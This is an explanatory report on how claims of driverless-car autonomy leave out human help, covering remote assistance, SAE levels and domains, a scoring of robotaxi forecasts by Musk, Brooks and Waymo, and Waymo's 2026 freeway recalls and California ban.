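# Hidden human help and the missed forecasts of driverless cars: how to judge claims of machine autonomy

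## The parts of a driverless service and the words used for them

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with nobody at the wheel. Several companies now carry paying passengers this way in American and Chinese cities. These services arrived later than promised and in a narrower form. For more than a decade, executives and engineers named years in which cars would drive themselves anywhere, and most of those years passed without it happening. Each service runs in a limited area, after long preparation by people, and has staff on call who can help a car remotely.

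An autonomy claim is a statement that a system does a stated task without human help, in stated conditions and at a stated reliability. Few public claims have all of those parts. Hidden human scaffolding is human work that the system's performance depends on but the claim leaves out. The term does not imply fraud, since a company may describe its remote staff at length on its own website while a headline about the same cars omits them. Claims about AI software that writes programs or does office work can also leave out human help, so the vocabulary of driving is useful there too.

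### One trip and the people in it

Much of what outsiders know about the staff behind these vehicles comes from letters. In February 2026 the Office of Senator Markey asked seven operators in the United States about their remote staff. Gerardo Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*. Ryan McNamara answered for Waymo and Karen Steakley for Tesla, both of which run robotaxis. The industry takes most of its terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers know by its number, J3016. The two road incidents in the trip below also come from that standard.

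Preparation is the human work done before a run, such as a passenger's robotaxi trip across town. At most companies, employees first drive sensor-equipped cars along the city's streets, and colleagues turn the recordings into a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signals and signs. The software then drives the same streets while an employee sits at the wheel, ready to take over.

A depot worker charges and checks the car, and someone puts it into service. The passenger gets in and the car pulls away. For the first few miles the software drives without human help. Then the car meets roadworks that are not on its map, and the software sends a request for help. A remote worker looks at the scene and proposes a path around the cones, and the software drives it. A mile later the car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The remote worker sees through the cameras that it is an empty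 bag and tells the software to carry on.

After the passenger gets out, a remote worker may check whether the cabin is empty and clean, which McNamara's letter describes as one of the simpler tasks of Waymo's remote staff. Service staff clean the car, and mechanics repair it when needed. If the car breaks down or hits something during the trip, other people deal with the police, speak to the passenger and arrange a tow.

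### The driving task and who performs it

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time to move a vehicle through traffic. It includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can perform the entire task on a sustained basis. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is not an automated driving system because it performs only part of the task.

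Engineers build each system for particular places, roads, weather, hours and speeds, which make up its operational design domain. The domain can be very small. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

Sooner or later a sensor fails or the weather moves outside the domain. A person or the driving system must then bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The car may pull onto the shoulder or simply halt in its lane. A safe stop meets the standard's requirement even if the passenger is still far from their destination. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, note that the system can often resume driving by itself, but that in some situations it cannot.

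SAE International sorts driving features into six levels by who does which part of this work. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, but not both at once. The other four levels divide the work as follows.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Dealing with a failure or the edge of the domain | Where it works |
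|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Human driver, with limited help from the system | Human driver | Limited domain |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited domain |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited domain |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and must supervise throughout, even when their hands and feet have little to do. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, anyone in the car is a passenger. The old forecasts of cars that would drive themselves anywhere were in effect forecasts of Level 5, so a Level 4 service in one city does not fulfil them, however good it is. SAE International says it is incorrect to call such a service "full automation".

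The level number means little without the domain. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on closed courses with barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder job than a shuttle, despite its lower number. Under the standard, an accurate description of a feature therefore includes both its level and its domain.

### Help from inside the car and from afar

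A safety driver is a person in the vehicle who watches the system and can take over. SAE International uses the term "test driver". Some employees on board are not safety drivers, and companies have not always made the difference clear. *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans*, a July 2025 column in The Irish Times, reports that Aurora announced a driverless trucking service that May and within weeks moved an observer from the back seat to the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Aurora insisted that the observer would not operate the truck. Tesla's first robotaxis, launched in Austin in June 2025, had "safety monitors" in the front passenger seat.

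Remote assistance means that a distant person gives a vehicle information or advice, typically a path around roadworks, while its own system keeps driving. Remote driving means that a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation, since a human is still performing the driving task, only from somewhere else. According to *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021), a trip stays at Level 4 if remote assistance gets the car through a difficulty, but drops to the range of Levels 1 and 2 if someone has to drive the car remotely.

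Job titles are a poor guide to whether staff are assisting a vehicle or driving it remotely. Aurora's remote staff cannot drive its trucks, according to Interiano, and if nobody answers a request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Tesla also calls its staff "remote assistance operators", but according to Steakley's letter, they can take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. This is remote driving under SAE International's definition, regardless of the speed or how rarely it happens.

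Waymo describes its staff's work as assistance. *Advice, not control* (2026) says that they answer requests from the software, which can reject their advice, and that they do not watch any car continuously. Philip Koopman disputes the label in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", though he grants that they are not full teleoperators.

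The definitions leave some room for that dispute. Recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, and the car's system is supposed to perform all of that task during remote assistance. But when a remote worker recognises that an object in the lane is an empty bag, SAE International lists this as an example of remote assistance. Bogdoll and colleagues found it unclear where such help belongs and assigned it to Levels 4 and 5 by assumption. The line between advice and driving is clear enough for steering and braking but much less clear for judgement, which is mostly what remote staff supply.

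Hans and Walter give a practical reason why robotaxi companies have tended to choose assistance: the remote person's input replaces only what the car would otherwise have perceived for itself, so the rest of the software can stay as it is. They also argue that assistance works only once the car has stopped, whereas a remote driver can take over while it is moving. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and Waymo's account differs somewhat. McNamara writes that Waymo's system keeps driving while it waits for an agent and resolves the vast majority of its requests before the agent replies.

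### What a Level 4 label leaves out

None of the levels includes a figure for how often people help. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the designers intend the feature to do, and SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify that level. A prototype intended as Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 from its first day on the road, even if a safety driver has to step in.

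A feature that relies on a remote person to take over after a failure, even occasionally, is Level 3, not Level 4. Requests for advice don't affect the level, however many there are. A service that needs advice once in a thousand miles and one that needs it every mile can both be Level 4, though the second would need far more staff for the same traffic and would be disrupted much more if the staff were busy.

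The intervention rate, which is how often people help per mile, trip or task, would tell them apart. It needs a clear definition, because it could count either requests for help or the answers people give. If Waymo's software resolves most of its own requests, there will be far more requests than answers. Waymo and Aurora both declined to give the senator either figure.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on anyone outside it for important functions. Its standard would call such a vehicle "cooperative". The advice has had little effect on how companies talk.

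### Older warnings from robotics

Robin Murphy's law, named after the roboticist, described this pattern in print by 2004, well before the first robotaxi. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) quotes it: any deployed robot system "will fall short of the target level of autonomy", and the shortfall creates or worsens a lack of ways to coordinate with the people who must deal with the problem. The law is a rule of thumb drawn from experience, and the airport shuttles look like an exception to its first half, because their builders limited the domain to what the machine could handle. The second half is easier to overlook, because a team that expects its robot to work without human help has little reason to build good tools for the people who will have to help it.

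The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the human operator the parts they could not automate, which are often the hardest. The operator also has the dull work of watching a machine that seldom goes wrong, and meanwhile loses practice. Safety drivers and remote staff both have roughly this kind of job.

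Shneiderman also objects to scales such as SAE International's, which run in a single line from human control to full automation, because on such a scale more automation always means less human control. He proposes measuring the two separately, since a system can have a lot of both. Similarly, a robotaxi's software may do all the steering on a trip that still depends on the work of dozens of people.

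### The same words for software, and four questions

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Its harness is the software that gives the model those tools, along with memory, retries and instructions. Engineers often call the harness a "scaffold", but this report uses "scaffolding" only for human work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

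A reader can test a claim that a car or an agent is autonomous by asking, ideally in this order, what exactly was claimed, in what domain, after what preparation, and with what live help.

These terms can be applied to a sentence in Steakley's letter, where she writes that Tesla has operated a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. The sentence gives a task and a start date but doesn't state how reliable the service is, and "fully autonomous" is not a level of automation. It gives the domain only as a city, without specifying streets, hours or weather. The letter doesn't cover preparation, which the senator had not asked about. For live help, the service began with monitors in the passenger seats, whom the letter does not mention, and it has remote staff who can move a car themselves when all else fails. The senator asked how often the remote staff step in, but Steakley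 did not answer that question. She explains that answers to some of his inquiries would reveal trade secrets.

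## Scoring the driving forecasts: what was promised and what arrived

A forecast about driverless cars is an autonomy claim with a date, and it usually leaves out the same details as other autonomy claims. To score one, a reader records the exact words, the speaker, the occasion and the date, then converts phrases like "next year" into a calendar deadline. The reader also decides what would count as success before looking at what happened, because it is easy to choose a definition afterwards that gives the answer one wanted.

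Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made a forecast at the company's Autonomy Day event in April 2019 that is a good example to practise scoring. He said he was "very confident" that Tesla would have autonomous robotaxis the following year, though not everywhere, because some regulators would not yet have approved them. He added that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road".

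That is two forecasts. The weaker is that Tesla would have some robotaxis, in at least one place that allowed them, by the end of 2020. The stronger is that it would have a million. Both failed. Tesla's robotaxi service did not open until June 2025, and on 4 December 2026 the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,958 Teslas. The proviso about regulators does not excuse the failure, because Tesla had not finished the product. In July 2020 Musk was still promising the "basic functionality" of Level 5 by the end of that year.

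Some of Musk's other statements are vaguer, but a statement can be specific enough to score even if it is too vague to support a fraud claim. Tesla investors sued in 2023, alleging that he had misled them about the timeline. Tesla's lawyers replied that his statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. In September 2024 a federal judge in California agreed and dismissed the case, but allowed the investors to refile.

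### Musk's record

Musk made more than thirty dated forecasts about self-driving Teslas between 2013 and early 2026. The early ones were for two or three years ahead. From 2018 he usually named the end of the current year or the next one, and when that date passed he named a later one. The misses had little visible effect on his confidence. In February 2019 he said that by the end of that year a Tesla would find its owner in a car park and complete the whole trip without an intervention, and added, "That is not a question mark." By July 2023 he was conceding that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again, and the forecast he made then also failed.

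At least two of the forecasts came true. In June 2025 Musk gave a date later that month for the first Tesla to drive itself from the factory to a customer's home. A car made the trip of about 15 miles with nobody aboard and, by his account, no remote help. In January 2026 he said that production of the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, would start in April. Production did start that month, though very slowly. When he made these forecasts, both events were at most a few months away and largely under Tesla's control.

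### Twelve forecasts and their results

Musk's optimism was not unusual. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) lists twenty forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. According to Brooks, none of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true.

Brooks published his own forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has scored them in public every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Waymo has made promises too. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company planned to enter more than 20 additional cities that year, some of them abroad.

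| Made | Forecaster and occasion | Forecast | Date | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Musk | Cars drive 90 per cent of miles themselves | 2016 | Missed |
| December 2015 | Musk, interview with *Fortune* | "Complete autonomy" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| By 2017 | Major executives, on Brooks's list | Eighteen forecasts about self-driving cars | By 2025 | All missed, as Brooks scores them |
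| April 2017 | Musk, TED talk | A drive from California to New York with no controls touched | End of 2017 | Missed |
| January 2018 | Brooks, blog | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Right; Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| January 2018 | Brooks, blog | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Open, probably right |
| January 2018 | Brooks, blog | A driverless taxi in a major US city with arbitrary pick-up points | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed |
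| April 2019 | Musk, Autonomy Day | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021 | Musk, earnings call | The car drives itself more reliably than a person | End of 2021 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Musk | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Opened that month, with a monitor in each car |
| January 2026 | Musk | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to a half of the United States | End of 2026 | Open; eight metropolitan areas |
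| February 2026 | Waymo | More than 20 additional cities | End of 2026 | Open; nine more US areas by October |

Musk's forecasts fail if the predicted event comes late or never. A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes early, so someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside everything would rarely be wrong. Brooks therefore deserves more credit for the entries where his date was close to the event. His ten-city entry did well by that measure, since Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and eleven areas by July 2026. In the same entry, Brooks expected people to drive these cars at other times of day, and he now thinks he believed too much of the hype on that point.

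### What was on the road in late 2026

Waymo runs by far the largest service in the United States. Sources from the same few weeks give it 13, 14 or 15 areas, and 15 is correct. In July 2026 Quartz (2026) listed 11, from Atlanta to San Francisco. Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened at the start of September, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14. Las Vegas followed on 14 September, at first only around the Strip (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*). By the end of October Waymo's own map had 15, according to Hong.

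*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), a German blog post from 1 September, gives the figure of 13. But its table has the same eleven areas as Quartz's list, and three more opened that day, so 13 looks like an addition error. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) gave a count of 15 in mid-August, when four of the cities had not yet opened to the public. That count probably included places where only Waymo's employees could ride.

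A service can also be called "open" before everyone can use it. Waymo at first admitted riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa gradually from a long list of sign-ups. People in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could not all download the app and hail a car until 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes. Herger reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, and dozens in some of the newest areas. The estimates for all areas add up to at least 3,600 cars, about twice the total of the estimates Brooks quoted for August 2025.

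In October Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, most of them in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to put California at about 357,000 rides a week in September. That leaves perhaps 150,000 for the twelve areas elsewhere. The number of cities has therefore grown much faster than the number of rides outside California, so a forecast that counts cities will look better than one that counts rides.

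Waymo has a mixed record of keeping its promises. It promised to open in five new cities in 2026 (Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando), and all five were open by July. In February, when it served six areas, it announced a larger plan. That plan was well behind schedule at the end of October, when Waymo had added nine areas in the United States but had not yet launched in London or Tokyo.

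That growth also bears on Brooks's fifty-city entry, which he declared settled in the middle of 2026, eighteen months early. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo instead tripled to 15, and tripling again would bring it to 45. His entry also counts big cities, while Waymo counts areas, which can include more than one big city. Its San Francisco area extends to San Jose, which is itself one of the hundred biggest. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

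Tesla carries passengers with nobody supervising from inside the car in eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. These service areas range from 24 square miles in Tampa to 690 in Austin. Tesla's largest service area, about 1,100 square miles around San Francisco, still has a safety driver in every car.

Tesla's robotaxis had driven a little over 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars drove ten times as far in California alone between July and September, although nearly half of those miles were without a passenger. Tesla overtook Waymo in the Texas register in November, but the register counts cars with permission to operate, whether or not they carry passengers. It listed 1,297 Waymo vehicles that month, while the Bloomberg estimates for Waymo's four Texas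 cities add up to only about 500.

Tesla's service is small, but it has already done better than one sceptical forecast predicted. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that the Cybercab, its planned taxi without a steering wheel, was years from any realistic deployment. The Cybercab began carrying paying passengers in Austin that September, and Texas had registered 1,224 Cybercabs by early December.

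Amazon's Zoox also uses vehicles with no steering wheel. It runs in limited parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco and began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. That summer, Brooks described the San Francisco service as small and "still not really available to the public".

### The same services under three definitions

Much of the argument over whether driverless cars have arrived is about which of three things people have in mind.

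The first definition of a driverless car is Level 5, which requires the car to drive itself anywhere. Musk's practical version, which he called the acid test in April 2025, is whether an owner can go to sleep in the car and wake up at the destination. The second definition accepts a limited area and requires only that nobody in the car is driving or supervising. The third also accepts a limited area but allows no human help during the trip, including remote help.

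| Service | Any car, anywhere | Nobody in charge in the car, limited area | Nobody helping at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | Yes, in 15 US areas | No, remote staff advise the cars |
| Tesla | No, privately owned cars still need a supervising driver | Yes in eight areas, no around San Francisco | No, remote staff can advise or move the cars |
| Zoox | No | Yes, in parts of two cities | No, remote staff advise the vehicles |

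The entry in the last column depends on whether one scores the service or a single trip. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops in California between July and September at which Waymo's remote team helped a car, or about four for every hundred rides. Even if each stop had occurred on a different ride, about 96 rides in a hundred would have had none. The count may not include help given to moving cars. Most passengers probably rode without their car receiving help at a stop, but the service could not have operated without the people on call.

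Very few of the missed forecasts become correct under a different definition. When Musk's deadlines of 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2021 passed, Tesla had no driverless passenger service in even one neighbourhood, so those forecasts fail under all three definitions. The definition does change how late they were. If a limited area is enough, the "complete autonomy" he expected by the end of 2017 arrived about eight years late, in January 2026, when Tesla took the monitors out of some cars in Austin. It has not arrived yet if the car has to work anywhere.

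Only two verdicts in the table of forecasts clearly change. One is for Musk's promise of an unsupervised service in Austin in June 2025. The service opened to invited passengers on 22 June, with a safety monitor in each car who had a button to stop it. "Unsupervised" was Musk's own word, and a person who sits in the car to watch it and stop it is supervising, so the promise was kept on time only if the test is whether the driver's seat was empty. The fair verdict is that the promise was met seven months late, or is still unmet if remote staff also count as supervision.

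The other is Brooks's entry on arbitrary pick-up points, and it is much harder to judge.

### Brooks and the taxi that stops anywhere

Brooks argues that the meaning of "self-driving" has changed. When he made his forecasts, he says, people imagined a family car that would take its owner anywhere they asked, with no driver on board or operating it remotely. Now they mean a taxi that feels like an Uber without a driver in the front seat. Companies that promised the family car, or investors who funded it, can now cite the taxi as proof that the promise was kept.

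He is right about the change, and Musk's forecasts changed in the same way. In 2016 Musk talked of an owner summoning a car from across the country. By 2025 he was talking about ride-hailing and the share of the population it would reach. Scoring the 2016 promise by the terms of the 2025 one would be far too generous.

But Brooks has used the same argument to protect his own score. In 2018 he wrote that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off locations would come to a major US city no earlier than 2032, "even in a restricted geographical area". For comparison, he added that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date.

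He put Waymo in a category he introduced that year, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking the entry wrong. The category is for things that look like what he said would take much longer but are not, in his view, what the companies had promised. His reasons were that people help the cars remotely and that the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

Anyone who took the other side of the bet will see the first reason as a change of rules after the result. The 2018 entry does not mention remote helpers. Brooks says that a car that relies on them falls short of Level 4, but SAE International's standard allows remote assistance at that level. Even his own account of what people used to mean rules out only a remote driver who gives control inputs, and Waymo denies that its staff do this. Koopman's objection to that denial would support Brooks, but the wording of the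 forecast does not settle the matter.

Still, his position is partly defensible. He was answering executives who talked about cars that drove themselves, and few listeners in 2018 would have pictured an office full of people looking through the cameras. He also raised the objection before Waymo's service had grown large. In January 2024 he refused to count Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, as having run the first driverless taxi service in San Francisco in 2023, because Cruise had admitted that people intervened a few per cent of the time. He had nothing to gain by refusing, since his forecast said 2021 at the earliest and a 2023 start would have been consistent with it.

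Brooks's later scoring is less consistent. In mid-2026 he decided that services with remote helpers would count towards the fifty-city entry after all, because "the world has changed out from under me". As he says, this made the test harder for him, but he expected to pass it either way. He did not make the same concession on the 2032 entry, where it would probably have cost him the point. He may also have a professional reason to care whether a system relies on remote help, since his current company sells warehouse robots that, he says, run with no remote operations.

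His second reason is better, because the forecast included the word "arbitrary" from the start. Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025. He reports that the app chose where to pick him up, and that the car rarely dropped him right at his house and gave no warning when it would stop somewhere else. A human driver can usually do better on a steep street with cars parked on both sides.

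How much this matters depends on what Brooks meant "arbitrary" to exclude. Another entry in the same 2018 table describes a more primitive service with dedicated pick-up and drop-off points, which he imagined as marked places, like bus stops, that nobody else could use. Waymo's cars are clearly well past that. They take passengers between addresses all over the city, though they sometimes leave them a short walk away. The forecast failed in 2024 if "arbitrary" only rules out dedicated stops, but it is still open if the word is read literally, because a passenger cannot pick any spot and count on the car stopping there.

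The second reading seems fairer. The entry was about when a city would have a driverless service that people could use much as they use a taxi, and San Francisco had one eight years before Brooks's earliest date. Brooks is correct that a taxi service with no human help at all has not arrived, but that would have been a different forecast. He could have made clear which forecast he meant by adding a sentence in 2018 on whether a car with remote helpers counts as driverless.

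## Where and when the car is allowed to drive

By mid-November 2026, Waymo had taken its driverless cars off every freeway in the United States, but it still served 15 areas in the country. A count of cities would not show this change, which appears only in the operational design domain.

### Who sets the limits

A company proposes its own domain. In California, where Waymo gives most of its rides, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then decides where driverless cars may operate, and its Public Utilities Commission must approve any service that charges passengers.

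California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to name the domain in its application and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also list conditions that the cars cannot handle reliably, such as certain weather or types of road, and describe what a car will do when it meets one. The rules allow the car to stop by itself, keep going until it reaches a safer place to stop, or pass control to a driver, who may be remote. The company needs further approval before it adds an area, a road type or new hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For most companies, that approval also requires at least 25,000 test miles across the intended domain.

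Approval can take weeks or most of a year. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for Waymo. In August 2023 the commission allowed paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. It added parts of Los Angeles in March 2024, seven weeks after the DMV had approved them, and San José in May 2025, nine weeks after the DMV. The DMV approved the next expansion, to more of Northern and Southern California, in November 2025, and Waymo applied to the commission in late January 2026. San Diego's transit agency protested, citing the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 and asking that cities have a say. The commission's staff rejected the protest as an attempt to reopen settled policy and approved the expansion on 14 August 2026.

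A company can have permission to drive in an area without offering a service there. When the DMV approved that expansion, CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that Waymo had no timetable for most of the new territory. The exception was San Diego, where it planned to start service in mid-2026.

### How to read a restriction

The March 2025 version of the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) is a table with an entry for each permit. Mercedes-Benz could run its system on certain freeways and highways, by day, at up to 40 miles per hour. Nuro, which built small delivery vehicles, could operate at 25 to 35 miles per hour in fair weather, including light rain. Waymo's entry listed many cities, followed by "All times of day and night", "All rain, fog, and other conditions" and "All Speeds".

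| Limit | Where to find it in California | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | Permit table, map filed with the commission, company's app | Which parts of a listed city count, and which permitted places have no service |
| Road type | Permit table for some companies, company announcements, recall reports | Whether passengers can use freeways today |
| Weather | Permit table | How much rain or standing water stops the service, and how often |
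| Hours | Permit table | Temporary closures |
| Speed | Permit table | Whether the figure is the car's own speed or the posted limit |
| Action at the edge | Company's application to the DMV | Any public description, since the permit table has no column for it |

A company's permit can allow much more than its service offers. Waymo's entry already covered all speeds in March 2025, eight months before the company opened freeway rides to the public. An early notice from the California DMV limited Waymo to roads of up to 65 miles per hour and, in bad weather, to rain and light fog. The map in Waymo's filing for Northern California shows the old area in a darker shade than the new one, and its caption gives the date of approval but nothing about roads or weather. The written notice that a company must send to local authorities before it starts should have more detail, because the DMV's rules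 require it to list every public road the cars will use, along with the days and times.

Some limits are much easier for the software to follow than others. A car can check limits on place, time and speed by comparing its position with a map and reading its clock and speedometer. But a rule against entering floods or closed lanes works only if the car detects the flood or closure, which it may do badly. A Level 4 car should stop safely at the edge of its domain, but it will keep driving if it doesn't detect the edge.

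In April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch on a 40-mile-per-hour road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. The software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water, according to the regulator's letter on the recall, NHTSA (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its own weather limits, a change that would not appear in a permit table.

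Officials can also shrink the domain for a few hours. Since July 2026 the California DMV has required companies to be ready for messages from emergency services that mark an area as closed. After receiving one, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

### Waymo's first year on the freeways

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, the first company in the United States to do so, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. It planned to add Austin, Atlanta and other cities.

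The following spring, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a ramp closure and into a construction zone on 11 April, and the same thing happened five times on 19 April, according to a Washington Times (2026) summary of Waymo's recall filing. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

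In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or did both. Better detection alone might not fix the second fault, because a car could detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and had vehicles back on freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a web page that reproduces the regulator's data. Public freeway rides did not resume until 29 July, beginning in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). By November Austin also had freeway rides, bringing the total to five of 15 areas.

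The fix was not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two episodes that the DMV singled out. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway police who were running a traffic break.

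Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. A Waymo went briefly onto the shoulder to get past one, and an officer swerved in front of it. No sign or cone marks this kind of closure, so a car has to infer from the patrol car's movements that the road ahead is closed.

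On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. The order became public six days later. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers and equipment in them. They had done so despite the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the incidents of 18 May.

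The DMV can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", but its rules otherwise require 30 days' written notice. To get the order lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their domain, though the department set no date for this.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin while it reviewed its performance. It continued to test on freeways but went back to having trained specialists at the wheel as safety drivers. Its service on surface streets continued.

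Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes, where Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. Waymo still had no final fix for the freeway fault at the end of November, and no news of a return to the freeways had appeared by 5 December.

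It is hard to tell whether the June update helped. The filings list 13 entries into construction zones over five weeks in spring and 11 closed-lane incidents over six weeks in autumn, but without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, those counts are consistent with a large improvement or none. Waymo may also have defined an incident differently in the two periods. A company's announcement of a fix is weak evidence that the problem is solved. The federal regulator is also examining whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the known violations came after the company said it had installed the remedy.

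Forecasting that a service will start by a certain date is different from forecasting that it will be running on that date. "Waymo will offer public freeway rides by the end of 2026" came true in November 2025, and later suspensions could not make it false. "Waymo will be offering public freeway rides at the end of 2026" will be false unless the company resumes them within weeks. The second forecast is more useful to someone planning around the service, but it has to allow for reversals. Waymo's freeway service stopped twice in about twelve months and was available in at least one place for roughly ten of them. One company's first year is too little evidence to estimate a general rate of reversal, but it shows that the rate is above zero.

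### Easy miles and hard miles

A domain restriction also affects what a reader can conclude from a good record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 per cent of the miles people want to travel are easy for a driving system, and that it fails once in every 100,000 of them. The other 5 per cent are hard, and it fails once in every 500 of those.

In 100,000 miles of ordinary travel, the system would average 0.95 failures over 95,000 easy miles and 10 failures over 5,000 hard miles. The total is 10.95 failures, or about one per 9,100 miles, which is eleven times the rate on easy miles alone. More than 90 per cent of the failures happen on the hard miles. A company that drives only the easy miles can truthfully report one failure per 100,000 miles, but that figure doesn't show how often the system would fail if it drove everywhere.

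The overall distance between failures is the total number of miles divided by the total number of failures. Averaging the two distances instead, with 95 per cent of the weight on 100,000 miles and 5 per cent on 500, gives about 95,000 miles, which is far too high because the hard miles barely affect the result.

The same invented numbers show which kind of progress matters for a forecast.

| Change to the system | Easy miles per failure | Hard miles per failure | Overall miles per failure |
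|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 500 | about 9,100 |
| Ten times better on easy miles | 1,000,000 | 500 | about 9,900 |
| Ten times better on hard miles | 100,000 | 5,000 | about 51,300 |

If a company drives only the easy miles and reports a tenfold improvement there, the overall rate has barely moved, so anyone who expects the full service to improve at the same pace will be far too optimistic. A forecast of cars that drive anywhere needs evidence from the hard miles, and a restricted service produces little of it.

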